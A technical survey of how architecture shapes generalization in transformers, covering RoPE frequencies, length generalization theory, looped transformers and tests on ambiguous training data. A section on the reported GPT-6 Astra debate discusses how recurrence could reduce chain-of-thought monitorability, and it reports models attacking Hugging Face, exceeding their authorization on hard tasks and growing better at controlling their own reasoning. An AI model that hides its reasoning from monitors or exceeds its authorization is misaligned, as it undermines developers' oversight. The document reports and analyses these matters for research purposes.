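In a context of 2,048 tokens, the 23 slowest-rotating pairs of dimensions do not complete a full rotation. Liu (2026), in *Rotary Positional Embeddings as Phase Modulation*, argues that the longest wavelength must exceed the context length, or distant positions become ambiguous. Raising the base increases the wavelengths, but if the base is too large, rounding errors erase the smallest rotations.

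Fourier features also use sines and cosines of position, and their dot products also depend only on the displacement. With Fourier features, each training example is a single position, so the displacement determines the neural tangent kernel (NTK). A transformer's training example is a whole sequence, so its NTK compares sequences. RoPE's waves act inside the attention scores, with coefficients a and b that depend on the tokens and change during training. A high RoPE frequency helps a head tell neighboring positions apart, but the NTK result does not imply that the model will learn rapidly varying functions of its input sooner. Liu likewise notes that analyses of added sinusoids do not fully describe RoPE, which is multiplicative.

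### What multiplication does to attention

ALiBi and T5 add the same number for every pair of tokens at a given distance. With RoPE, the effect of distance can depend on what the tokens are. In *Deconstructing Positional Information*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the difference with six-layer transformers on two artificial tasks. In one, the model had to find two trigger words and classify the distance between them. RoPE learned this fastest and reached 92.6% accuracy, while NoPE reached 3.5% and T5's scheme also failed.

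The other task was to count trigger words regardless of their position. ALiBi's fixed distance penalty hurt performance the most. Gu and colleagues report 69.4% for RoPE and 77.7% for NoPE in one comparison, but elsewhere describe RoPE as nearly matching the schemes without a positional bias, so the size of its disadvantage is unclear.

In the same experiments, RoPE concentrated the distance task in a single first-layer head. Switching off that head cut accuracy by about 60%, while switching off any other had little effect. Giving RoPE to only one or two heads worked almost as well as giving it to all of them. An analysis of the gradients suggests that a head with a small early lead receives an ever larger share of the learning signal. A DeepSeek design that gives every head one part with rotation and one without spread the work across heads. It scored 88.3% on the distance task and 97.4%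 on counting.

### Longer sequences as a test

Short sequences often fit several rules, and only longer ones show which rule a model has learned. For example, Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie (2026), in *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage*, trained a small RoPE model on sequences of eight item–label pairs followed by a query, where the right answer was always the label of the fifth pair. The model could have learned to look near the middle of the sequence or to look back a fixed number of tokens. When tested with 16 pairs, where the two rules give different answers, it looked back the fixed distance.

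The researchers then divided every RoPE frequency by two, a method called position interpolation. A distance of 14 tokens then produced the same rotation as a distance of 7 had in training. With the same trained weights, the model now attended towards the middle of the longer sequence, so changing the positional encoding alone had switched it from one rule to the other.

Kazemnejad and colleagues compared the schemes by testing models on sequences longer than those they were trained on. They trained models with about 107 million weights from scratch on ten tasks, including copying, sorting, addition and parity. On most tasks, the training sequences were up to 20 long and the test sequences up to 40. Nearly all the models did almost perfectly at familiar lengths. At greater lengths, NoPE and T5's scheme ranked best, ALiBi came in the middle, and RoPE and added sinusoids did badly. The NoPE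 models' attention patterns were most similar to those of models using T5's scheme, which suggests that the NoPE models had learned to use relative distance.

The ranking may not hold for large pretrained models. The researchers later trained three models with about a billion weights on computer code, with a context of 1,024 tokens. RoPE again failed on longer text, while NoPE and ALiBi worked on text up to almost twice the training length. But after further training on the original tasks, all three models did equally well, because even the long test problems were much shorter than 1,024 tokens.

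RoPE's poor result is surprising, since its attention scores depend on position only through relative distance. One explanation is that different tasks need different distances. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) reports a task where the right token was always a fixed number of places back. As sequence length grew from 12 to 48, accuracy with RoPE fell only from 100% to 83%. With absolute positions, it dropped to about 7% outside the training range, close to the 5% expected from guessing. RoPE's score is the same function of distance at every length, so the highest-scoring distance changes only if a longer sequence adds one that scores higher.

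This becomes a disadvantage when the correct distance grows with the length of the sequence. *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* (2026) proves that a relative encoding whose score peaks at a single distance cannot generalize to longer inputs in such tasks. To copy a string of n tokens by position, a model must attend about n places back at every step. A head that has learned to attend 20 places back will pick the wrong token in a string of 40. RoPE therefore makes attending a fixed number of places back an easier rule than attending back by the length of the string.

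Changing the training data can also reverse the ranking of NoPE above RoPE. *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) trained models on a main task together with a related auxiliary task, and found that RoPE was consistently better than NoPE at transferring length generalization between the tasks.

### The shortest program a transformer can run

*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley et al., 2023) proposed a measure of simplicity designed for transformers. It builds on RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to attention and to calculations on single tokens. RASP has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. The paper's version, RASP-L, also restricts arithmetic on positions. A program may compare two positions or move to the next or previous one, but it may not, for instance, divide a position by two. Each line of a RASP-L program compiles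 into at most one transformer layer.

Zhou and colleagues conjectured that a transformer will probably generalize to longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length and the training data are varied enough to rule out any shorter program. The conjecture is based on a simple model in which transformers learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits the training data. This is a simplicity bias measured by program length, although Zhou and colleagues do not claim that the trained weights implement the program.

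They tested it with learned position vectors, shifting the examples around the context window so that every vector received training.

| Task | Short RASP-L program? | Result on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Count from one number to another | Yes | Near perfect at length 100 after training up to 50 |
| Copy a string without repeated tokens | Yes | Perfect at 50 after training up to 40 |
| Find the most frequent token | Yes | Median accuracy of 50% at 60 after training only up to 10 |
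| Sort numbers | Yes | Strong at 50 after training up to 35 or more |
| Copy a string of two repeating tokens | No | Failed |
| Addition, parity | No | No better than chance with 5 or more extra tokens |

The natural method for parity needs a loop, which RASP-L does not allow. Copying a string with no repeated tokens is easy because the model can find the previous occurrence of the current token and output the token after it. If tokens repeat, the model has to calculate positions.

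The most persuasive evidence comes from changes that the conjecture predicted would help. The researchers had the model write sums starting from the last digit, so that each carry depended only on digits already written, and added markers for matching up the digits. In most runs, the model then added 50-digit numbers perfectly after training on somewhat more than 40 digits, even when the carry ran through the whole number. With the digits in the usual order, models failed on such carries until the training data included many long ones. Writing out intermediate steps helped with parity, where it replaces the loop, but hurt with finding the most frequent token, where the steps were harder to compute than the answer. Zhou and colleagues also built a task where polynomial degree, a popular measure of simplicity, predicted the wrong generalization and RASP-L predicted the right one.

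### What later theory confirmed and corrected

RASP-L lacked a full formal definition, so nobody could prove that a task had no short program. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) replaced it with C-RASP, whose programs count the earlier tokens that meet some condition and compare the counts. Programs in an extended version can also check nearby tokens and repeating patterns of positions, such as every second position.

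An idealized learner chooses a transformer that fits every input up to length n/2 while keeping the number of layers and heads, the size of the weights, the precision and the attention between distant positions low. If a C-RASP program for the task exists, this learner is provably correct up to length n once n is large enough. In experiments, transformers trained on lengths up to 50 were tested on lengths 101 to 150. Of 17 simple formal languages, 13 had a program in an extended version of C-RASP. Transformers with learned position vectors generalized on those 13 and failed on the other four.

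The theory also shows how the encoding changes what counts as simple. One example is the task of checking whether a string consisting only of the letter *a* has even length. The extended version has a program for this, which checks whether the last position is even. The version without positions, which predicts what NoPE can learn, has no program for it. If other letters may appear between the *a*'s, the task becomes ordinary parity, and neither version has a program.

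*Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) uses simplicity to explain why transformers fail to generalize to longer inputs on some tasks. Transformers may be able to represent a task outside C-RASP at any given length, but longer inputs require a larger model or larger weights. A learner biased toward simple solutions will learn one that works only for the lengths it has seen.

Huang and colleagues' guarantee covers learned position vectors and NoPE, but not RoPE or ALiBi. *Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE* (2026) partly fills this gap for RoPE. RoPE's usual rotations, such as 1 radian per token, never repeat exactly. A rotation of 180° per token repeats every two tokens, so it would separate even from odd positions perfectly. Models with specially constructed repeating rotations did generalize on languages that require distinguishing positions in this way.

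The guarantee also does not specify how long the training inputs must be. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves that no algorithm can compute a sufficient training length for C-RASP in general, even for programs that correspond to two-layer transformers. For transformers with fixed numerical precision, a bound exists, but it grows exponentially.

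Transformers do not generalize on parity restricted to strings with at most 50 *a*'s, even though it has a C-RASP program. This apparent counterexample shows why a program's length matters as well as its existence. Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, point out that this program has to list every even number up to the limit, so its size grows with the limit. A program that checks whether a string has more than 1,000 *a*'s only has to write down the number 1,000, which takes ten binary digits. They proved that the number of training examples needed is at most exponential in the program's size. This upper bound is huge for restricted parity but moderate for the threshold check. Restricted parity may need fewer examples than the bound allows, but the result supports Zhou and colleagues' original emphasis on short programs.

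### How training selects frequencies

RoPE gives a model many frequencies, and the training data influence which ones it uses. Wu and colleagues measured how much each frequency contributes to the attention scores in the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B. With random weights, the contributions were almost equal. After training, a narrow range of low frequencies dominated, and this range was similar across different kinds of text.

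Their explanation uses 1 − cos(θr) to measure how well a frequency θ separates a token at distance r from one at distance 0. This rises with r until θr = π and then falls, so larger distances become confused with smaller ones. If the relevant information lies within W tokens, θ should therefore be at most π/W. Up to that limit, a higher frequency always separates distances better, so the best choice is π/W. For W = 128, this is about 0.025 radians per token, or one turn every 256 tokens.

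The prediction was tested by training a two-layer model on noisy sequences in which a hidden value stayed constant for blocks of B tokens. The model had to retrieve the token 16 places back, and only B varied, from 32 to 2,048. The average frequency it used was close to 3.02/B, compared with a predicted π/B.

The same account predicts when position interpolation works. Dividing the frequencies by α lets each frequency cover α times the distance but makes nearby positions harder to tell apart by the same factor. This helps if the relevant distances grow with the context, as they roughly do in natural language. It should help less with a long list of short arithmetic problems, where the digits that matter stay close together. With interpolation, Llama-2-7B got some answers right beyond its training length of 4,096 tokens, but its accuracy fell at every length.

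Karypis and colleagues let training adjust the frequencies, with one extra parameter per pair. When Tancik and colleagues tried this with Fourier features, the frequencies barely changed, but in this case they changed consistently across model sizes and random initializations. The fast pairs stayed close to their usual speeds, while the slow ones almost stopped rotating. The match between those parts of the query and key then hardly depends on the distance between tokens, much as in NoPE. With longer training sequences, the slowdown began at lower frequencies.

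Models with learned frequencies had lower loss than models with plain RoPE at all five sizes, from 52 million to 2.5 billion parameters. At the largest size, plain RoPE would need 3.4% more compute to match them. Retraining a 217-million-parameter model from scratch with the learned frequencies fixed gave about 64% of the gain, so part of the benefit comes from adjusting frequencies and weights together. The gain at that size exceeded the variation between random starts, but the largest models were each trained only once, on far less data than current language models.

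Without rescaling, the learned frequencies made models worse than plain RoPE on text beyond the training length. One pair had become a penalty on distance, with a wavelength of about 2.2 times the training length. For a training length of 2,048 tokens, this pair lowers a token's score up to a distance of about 2,260 tokens, which is half a wave. Beyond that, the wave changes sign and the pair raises the score. Rescaling this one pair prevented the sudden rise in error.

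## Looped transformers

In an ordinary transformer, every layer has its own weights, so a deeper model has more weights. A looped transformer instead applies the same block of layers several times to each token, a design also called recurrent depth. If a four-layer block runs six times, each token passes through 24 layers, but the model stores the weights of only four. It does about as much computation per token as an ordinary 24-layer model.

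### Why shared weights favor reusable steps

*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of naming the spouse of the performer of "Imagine". An ordinary transformer identifies John Lennon in its early layers and then has to retrieve his spouse in later ones. If training stored the marriage only in the early layers, the later layers can't retrieve it, and the model needs a second copy of the fact there. A looped transformer runs the same layers repeatedly, so it can use any stored fact on any pass.

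The random-weight prior suggests a similar advantage for repeated steps. Suppose one in 1,000 settings of a block's weights makes it follow one link in a chain. A looped model with random weights then has a 1 in 1,000 probability of following six links in six passes. In an ordinary model with six separate blocks, each block's weights must implement this step independently, which has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, unless the model computes the same function in some other way. Looping doesn't help a model store unrelated facts, and six separate blocks have more room for them than one shared block.

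Looping also suits algorithms that repeat a step. In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to add as many as 32 three-digit numbers without writing intermediate steps. On sums of 32 numbers, a single layer scored 0% when it ran once and 99.6% when it ran 12 times, compared with 100% for 12 separate layers. Parity, whose natural method needs a loop, may become easier too. Kohli and colleagues cite work by Fan and colleagues (2025) in which looped transformers generalized better to longer inputs on parity and binary addition, although training matched the number of loops to each problem.

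### Reasoning and memorization in language models

Saunshi and colleagues then trained language models on 250 billion tokens of text. The table compares their full-size model, which had 24 layers and about a billion weights, with a four-layer block run six times and with the same block run once. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. The other rows are average scores in percent. Closed-book questions test memorized facts, while open-book questions come with a text that contains the answer. Reasoning primitives are small puzzles, such as finding c when a = 3, b = 8 and c = a.

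| Measure | 24 separate layers | 4 layers, run 6 times | 4 layers, run once | Share of the gap that looping closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 7.40 | 8.79 | 10.12 | 48% |
| Closed-book questions | 11.2 | 6.7 | 1.8 | 52% |
| Open-book questions | 33.9 | 26.2 | 13.8 | 61% |
| Math word problems | 29.3 | 24.8 | 9.7 | 77% |
| Reasoning primitives | 47.5 | 56.9 | 19.4 | 133% |

Looping a smaller model closed about half of the gap between it and the full model in perplexity and memorization, and more of the gap on tasks that require reasoning. On the reasoning primitives, the looped model beat a model with six times as many distinct layers. A 12-layer block run twice beat the full model on math word problems, scoring 34.3% against 29.3%.

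The researchers also compared models at equal perplexity. Looped models did better than ordinary ones on open-book questions and math problems, and about the same on closed-book questions. But the looped models were also deeper, which could explain the difference. Another experiment kept depth and the number of weights fixed, and trained the 24-layer model with a penalty that pushed successive four-layer blocks towards the same weights. Perplexity hardly changed (7.38), but the score rose from 29.3% to 36.4% on math problems and from 47.5% to 57.2% on reasoning primitives. Memorization improved slightly. This is the best evidence that similarity between layers itself helps, although a penalty one-tenth as strong lowered the score on reasoning primitives to 42.5%. Saunshi and colleagues consider the cause of the bias an open question.

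*From Growing to Looping* (Kapl, Angelis and colleagues, 2026) confirmed only part of this pattern when it compared the same three designs using a 24-layer model with 1.7 billion weights. Running four layers six times closed 96% of the gap with the full model on reasoning primitives but only 10% on math word problems, where the looped model scored 3.4% and the full model 13.6%. A 12-layer block run twice scored 41.2% on reasoning primitives, against 34.6% for the full model, but it did worse on math problems and closed-book questions than 12 layers run once. Kapl and colleagues did not tune the training settings for looped models, which may have put them at a disadvantage. The gain on short chains of lookups therefore looks fairly robust, while the gain on math problems may depend on how the model is trained.

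Kapl and colleagues also found that a model can acquire a similar bias without sharing weights. They started with a shallow network and repeatedly duplicated its middle layers during training. The copies then trained separately, so the finished model had the same architecture as an ordinary 24-layer one. The better of two versions scored 48.0% on reasoning primitives and 18.2% on math problems, and it matched or slightly exceeded the ordinary model on memorization. Like the looped models, it relied more on its late layers and had activity patterns that repeated every four layers. The final architecture therefore does not fully determine this bias, which can also come from how the layers are built up during training.

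### Combining facts in new ways

Kohli and colleagues tested the "Imagine" argument on a synthetic set of 40,000 facts about 2,000 entities. The training data contained every fact on its own and 273,600 two-step questions that used only 95% of the facts. Each test question combined two facts from the other 5%, which the models had seen only individually.

A four-layer transformer that ran its layers once failed completely on these questions. With two passes it reached non-trivial accuracy, converging after about 7,000 epochs, and with four passes it converged after about 2,000. An ordinary eight-layer transformer, which has the same depth as four layers run twice, stayed at zero accuracy however long it trained. It could often identify the intermediate entity but failed at the second step, because nothing in training had led it to store the facts needed for that step in its later layers.

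The eight-layer model did learn to answer new questions about the facts it had practiced combining. Its training data fit both a general rule for combining facts and a narrower one that covers only the practiced facts. It learned the narrower rule, while the looped models learned the general one. The models were small and trained on artificial data, but the comparison held data and depth fixed.

### Running more loops than in training

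A looped model can in principle solve harder problems by running longer. In another experiment, Kohli and colleagues trained models on chains of up to 12 facts and allowed extra passes at test time. With the extra passes, a model trained with six passes could handle chains of 14 facts, and one trained with eight could handle 19. Further passes eventually made the answers worse, an effect called overthinking. The gap between the model's scores for the right answer and the highest-scoring wrong answer rose to a peak and then declined, and the peak was lower for longer chains. Varying the number of passes during training slowed the decline but did not prevent it.

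*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) tested the approach on a language model with 3.5 billion weights, trained on 800 billion tokens. The model has two opening layers, a looped block of four layers, and two closing layers. With 32 passes through the block, it is 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers deep but stores weights for only eight. The number of passes varied randomly during training so that the model would work with many different numbers of passes. More passes improved its results, and the gains continued to a higher number of passes on grade-school math problems than on simple science questions.

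Geiping and colleagues hoped that this design would favor "thinking" over memorizing. Their model provides limited evidence for this, because they could do only one large training run and chose data heavily weighted towards code and mathematics, which may encourage reasoning whatever the design. Labovich (2026), in *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers*, notes that the model's performance levels off beyond the number of passes used in training.

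Repetition makes training less stable because the effects of each pass compound. A block that enlarges some difference by 10% enlarges it about 21-fold over 32 passes, while a block that shrinks it by 10% leaves about 3%. Most ways of placing the normalization worked in Geiping and colleagues' small models, but their large model trained successfully only with normalization both before and after each attention layer and multilayer perceptron. Kohli and colleagues instead set the initial weights so that each block at first passed its input on unchanged.

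Labovich analyzed when a looped model can run indefinitely without losing its answer. The model needs a fixed point, which is a state that another pass leaves unchanged, and the fixed point must depend on the input. Suppose the input is the starting value of x, and each pass replaces x with 0.5x + 1. The result approaches 2 whatever the input is. If each pass instead replaces x with 0.5x plus the input, the result approaches twice the input. Labovich proved that if a network receives its input only at the start, it almost always has isolated fixed points, so it can at best assign each input to one of a predetermined set of end states.

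Supplying the input again on every pass and normalizing the result of each pass makes useful fixed points much easier to learn. Small models tested on chess, sudoku and running sums largely performed as predicted. On running sums, models trained on 32 bits and tested on 512 scored 0% in every configuration if they received the input only once. Stability does not guarantee that a model will generalize. In Kohli and colleagues' experiments, supplying the input again did not eliminate overthinking.

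### Loops that do different things

The same weights can also perform different operations on different passes. Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, trained looped transformers to follow a path through a graph for eight steps, checking only the final answer. On some paths, a model with eight loops mostly took one step per loop, which is the natural solution. On others, it mostly took two steps per loop and then stayed at the target. A model with six loops took an irregular number of steps per loop.

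The researchers then froze the six-loop model's weights and trained a small linear layer to adjust the internal state before one extra loop. One such layer made the model advance one step with 99.6% accuracy, and another made it advance two steps with 98.2%. The shared block had therefore learned at least two operations, and the incoming state determined which one it applied, largely by changing the attention pattern. When the researchers chained eight such adjustments in mixed order, accuracy fell to 10.1%.

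These results weaken the argument that sharing weights forces a model to learn a single reusable step. A looped model may still store special cases and use its internal state to select among them. Shared weights limit how much it can store, but training determines how it divides the computation across passes.

### Looping at a fixed training cost

Each extra pass uses computation that a developer could use for a larger ordinary model. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loop the Loopies!*, compared the two options at equal training time. Their looped model, Loopie, runs every layer twice and has 20 billion weights, of which it uses 2 billion per token. The ordinary model has 30 billion weights and uses 3 billion per token. Loopie was behind at first but overtook the ordinary model after about 600 billion tokens and stayed ahead until the comparison ended at 800 billion.

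Although the comparison held time equal, the researchers estimate that Loopie's layers do about 42% more computation per token. Storing fewer layers saved memory, which allowed larger batches and more efficient use of the hardware. Gao and colleagues stopped at two passes because further passes added less. Their results show that looping can be worth the extra computation. But the results are averages over eight benchmarks that mix knowledge with reasoning, so they don't show whether looping shifts the balance from memorization to reasoning.

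Loopie also repeats its layers in a different order. A standard three-layer looped transformer runs its layers in the order 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, but a three-layer Loopie would run them in the order 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3. Loopie therefore can't look up a fact stored in layer 1 once the token has reached layer 3. Kohli and colleagues' explanation of how looped transformers combine facts thus applies much less to Loopie, and the two kinds of looped transformer may generalize differently.

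### The debate over GPT-6 Astra

On September 1, 2026, the technology publication *The Information* reported that OpenAI's forthcoming model GPT-6 Astra used recurrent depth, citing an anonymous person with knowledge of the model's development (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt responded that, if true, this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

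The critics worried mainly about the chain of thought, the text a model writes as it reasons. Developers read this text to catch unwanted behavior, but looping lets a model do more computation before it writes anything. Kahn (2026) collected several objections in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network pointed out that chains of thought had helped investigators reconstruct a July incident in which OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face. Others worried less about Astra than about the precedent, since competitors might copy the technique and take it further.

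Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He said OpenAI cared deeply about monitoring chains of thought, and that monitoring might become harder for reasons unrelated to such changes in architecture.

OpenAI's public statements confirm less than much of the debate assumed. Pachocki gave a limit on depth and promised more details later. He did not deny that Astra uses recurrence, and when Hashim's publication asked for more information, OpenAI referred it to Pachocki's post. The closest thing to an acknowledgment is Kahn's report that OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of the looped architecture to keep the model's reasoning legible. The description of data and training in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does not mention recurrence. None of these statements gives the number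 of loops or identifies the layers that repeat.

The factor of two also does not show whether a model shares weights, because 100 separate layers have the same depth as 50 layers that run twice. Pachocki's figure is therefore relevant to how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down, but not to whether the model has the biases measured in looped transformers. People in the debate often treated these as one issue.

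#### Is the reasoning harder to read?

In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Tomek Korbak explained that in ordinary transformers, results from upper layers can reach the lower layers at later positions only through the visible tokens. A model therefore has to write down part of any sufficiently long computation, where a monitor can read it. Looping relaxes this limit by adding depth, as does adding ordinary layers. The relevant quantity is opaque serial depth, the longest run of computation between readable tokens.

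OpenAI's system card reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*, Korbak, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, attributed this to more intelligent models and not to "architecture changes". Pachocki's *An Alien Mind* (2026) gives three causes: models increasingly mix their reasoning with communication that developers have to supervise, they have become better at controlling their own reasoning, and better pretraining has made them much more capable without written reasoning.

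Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, also doubted that looping was responsible. According to a translation published by the Chinese outlet 华尔街见闻, Raschka argued that more capable models need less scratch work because they make fewer mistakes. For example, GPT-5.6 Luna needs 80% more tokens than Sol to reach similar performance, but nobody concludes from this that Sol is less interpretable.

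These explanations are plausible, but recurrence could also contribute. Pachocki listed greater capability without written reasoning as one of the causes, and the extra depth from looping could itself produce that capability. Separating the effects would require comparing versions of Astra that differ only in whether they loop, and OpenAI has not published such a comparison.

#### Does the model generalize differently?

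Astra behaves differently from Sol. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task exceeds its authorization. Sol, without its production safeguards, did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as Sol, according to the system card. Astra also scored 99.9% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3, and Sol scored 7.8%.

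None of these figures isolates the effect of the architecture, because OpenAI also changed the pretraining data, the grading during reinforcement learning and its alignment methods. Any of these changes could account for the improvements. No public evidence shows whether recurrence, if Astra uses it, helped or hurt the model's generalization.

Research on smaller models gives some reason to take the possibility seriously, because Kohli and colleagues' looped and ordinary transformers learned different rules from the same data. But those rules concerned how to combine facts, and none of the studies of looped models described here tested whether looping changes the goals or values a model learns. Pachocki writes that OpenAI has no satisfactory theory of generalization and that its main bet for checking alignment in practice is monitoring the chain of thought. If a new architecture changed how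 a model generalizes and also made its reasoning harder to read, OpenAI would have more trouble detecting the change in generalization.

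## When architecture decides how a model generalizes

Researchers can test whether two architectures generalize differently by training both on ambiguous data, which two or more rules fit perfectly, and then comparing their answers on inputs where the rules give different results. This is the closest laboratory analogue of asking whether training has produced a helpful model or one that merely satisfies its grader. The laboratory version is easier because researchers know the rules in advance and have no reason to expect the small networks to hide which one they learned.

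### Turning statements into questions

McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, trained networks to turn English statements into questions, which requires moving an auxiliary verb to the front. A word-order rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence, and a sentence-structure rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause. Both rules turn "My dog does bark" into "Does my dog bark?", but they disagree when the subject contains a clause with its own auxiliary. The sentence-structure rule turns "My dog that doesn't bark does sleep" into the correct question, "Does my dog that doesn't bark sleep?", while the word-order rule turns it into "Doesn't my dog that bark does sleep?"

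The training data contained no questions of this kind. Statements with such subjects appeared only in a second task, where the network had to copy them unchanged. The first word of a test question usually showed which rule a network had learned.

These were recurrent networks, which read one word at a time and update an internal state. The researchers compared three types of recurrent unit, the component that makes the update. LSTMs and the similar GRUs have gates that control what the state keeps, while simple units have none. The researchers also varied attention, which lets a network look back at the statement as it writes the question. Location-based attention chooses where to look without checking which words are there. Content-based attention takes the words into account, as a transformer does. The table shows how often the test questions began with the auxiliary of the main clause,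 as the median of 100 networks with different random seeds. (The seed determines the initial weights and the order of the training examples.)

| Recurrent unit | No attention | Location-based attention | Content-based attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Did not learn the task | 43% | 64% |
| GRU | 1% | 78% | 17% |
| LSTM | 2% | 5% | 1% |

Two of the combinations favored the sentence-structure rule, most of the others clearly favored the word-order rule, and the simple network with location-based attention was almost evenly split. Switching from location-based to content-based attention made simple networks more likely to follow sentence structure but made GRUs much less likely to. The effect of the attention type therefore depended on the network type, so testing each separately would not have predicted the result.

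The difference between GRUs and LSTMs is surprising because engineers often treat them as interchangeable. One cause seems to be that a GRU keeps the values in its state between −1 and 1, while some of the values in an LSTM's state can grow without limit. Unbounded values make it easier to count words, which is one way to track word order. To test this, McCoy and colleagues removed the limit from GRUs with location-based attention, and their score fell from 78% to 54%. Adding a limit to the corresponding LSTMs raised their score from 5% to 43%.

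### A preference that did not carry over

A network that follows sentence structure in questions might prefer sentence structure in general, or the task itself might favor that rule. The researchers checked with a second task, changing verbs from past to present tense. In "The boy near the dogs slept", the verb should become "sleeps" to agree with "boy", but a network that makes the verb agree with the nearest noun would write "sleep". The training sentences again fit both rules.

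All the ordinary recurrent networks that learned this task followed the nearest noun, including the two designs that had preferred sentence structure in questions. Median scores for the correct rule were between 0% and 4%. McCoy and colleagues conclude that these two designs have no general preference for sentence structure, and they leave open what bias the designs do have.

Only one design followed sentence structure in both tasks, scoring 99% and 94%. It combined words into phrases according to a grammatical tree, and the researchers supplied the correct tree for every sentence. With incorrect trees that always branched to the right, it scored 5% and 7%. An ordinary GRU that received the correct tree as brackets in the text scored 35% and 0%. Another network, designed to discover nested structure by itself, scored 5% on both tasks, so an architecture may lack the bias its designers intended.

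When the training data clearly supported the word-order rules, the tree-based network still learned them as well as it learned the sentence-structure rules. Its architecture determined which rule it learned from ambiguous data, but unambiguous examples could override this bias.

### Depth, training data and chance

Developers train modern language models on large amounts of general text before training them on a specific task. Mueller and Linzen (2023), in *How to Plant Trees in LMs*, took versions of the transformer T5 already trained on about 34 billion words of web text and trained them further on ambiguous questions and on an ambiguous task of turning active sentences into passive ones.

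Deeper models were more likely to follow sentence structure, and depth mattered more than width. In a regression of accuracy on the rescaled number of weights, the slope was 0.70 when the extra weights came from more layers, 0.25 when they came from wider multilayer perceptrons, and 0.13 when they came from longer token vectors. One shallow model had more weights than a deep, narrow one, but did about equally well on questions and significantly worse on passive sentences.

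The type of text had a large effect too. Mueller and Linzen trained models from scratch, and those that learned from 5 million words of speech addressed to children chose the correct auxiliary in 73% of test questions. With 10 million words of Wikipedia, the same architecture scored 46%. To score above 50%, it needed about 100 million words of general web text or a billion words of Wikipedia. With Wikipedia text, going from two to eight layers in each half of the model raised the score from 8% to 46%, but going to 16 layers raised it only to 48%.

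In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) kept the architecture fixed and changed only the statements that a six-layer transformer had to copy. The question examples always fit both rules. None of 50 training runs learned the sentence-structure rule when no copied statement had a clause inside its subject, but the runs strongly favored that rule when every copied statement had one. The copied statements decided which rule the model learned for questions, so how a model resolves an ambiguity can depend on parts of its training data that look unrelated.

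When Qin and colleagues mixed the two kinds of statement, the outcome depended partly on the random seed. Some runs settled on one rule and applied it to nearly all the test questions. Others kept switching between the rules during training, although their accuracy on familiar kinds of questions stayed perfect. The outcome also depended on the number of different grammatical structures among the copied statements. With fewer than 5, the models memorized the structures and learned no general rule. With 5 to 20, training was unstable, and with 50 or more, the models reliably learned a rule.

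Li, Kaufmann and colleagues found that design choices interact in transformers too (*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, 2025). They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets as acceptable or unacceptable. Every acceptable training string was properly nested, like "(())", and every unacceptable one had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A model could therefore classify all the training strings correctly by checking the nesting or just by comparing the two totals. The two rules give different answers for ")(", which has equal totals but is not properly nested.

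All the models judged at least 99% of familiar strings correctly. On the new strings, 66 models always compared totals, and 61 of these had only one layer. Another 28, all with two or three layers, followed the nesting rule at least 90% of the time. Two-layer models tended more towards nesting than three-layer ones, so here too more depth did not always help. The number of attention heads had no significant effect.

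Weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero during training, made nesting more likely in two-layer models but made comparing totals more likely in models with one or three layers. Engineers often think weight decay favours simpler solutions. In this experiment, which rule counted as simpler seems to have depended on the number of layers.

Li and colleagues also trained LSTMs on the brackets. None learned to compare totals, and all came closer to the nesting rule, whereas LSTMs in the question task had followed word order. LSTMs therefore can't be said to prefer either hierarchy or linear order in general. They may have come closer to the nesting rule because an LSTM reads from left to right and can record a misplaced bracket as soon as it appears. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) describes this tendency to update a stored state at every step as the characteristic bias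 of recurrent networks. Transformers can learn tasks that require such updating fairly efficiently for one fixed input length, but they need much more data to learn them for several lengths at once.

Random seeds complicate all these comparisons. Simple recurrent networks with content-based attention had a median score of 64% on questions, but individual networks ranged from 17% to 90%. Among the bracket models, changing only the initial weights or only the order of the data could shift the result by more than 90 percentage points. If a laboratory trained only one model of each architecture and the models followed different rules, it could not tell whether the architecture or chance was responsible.

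### When every architecture chooses the same feature

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* found that fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all generalized the same way, relying only on the simplest feature. A fully connected network given one simple feature and 249 complex ones still used only the simple one.

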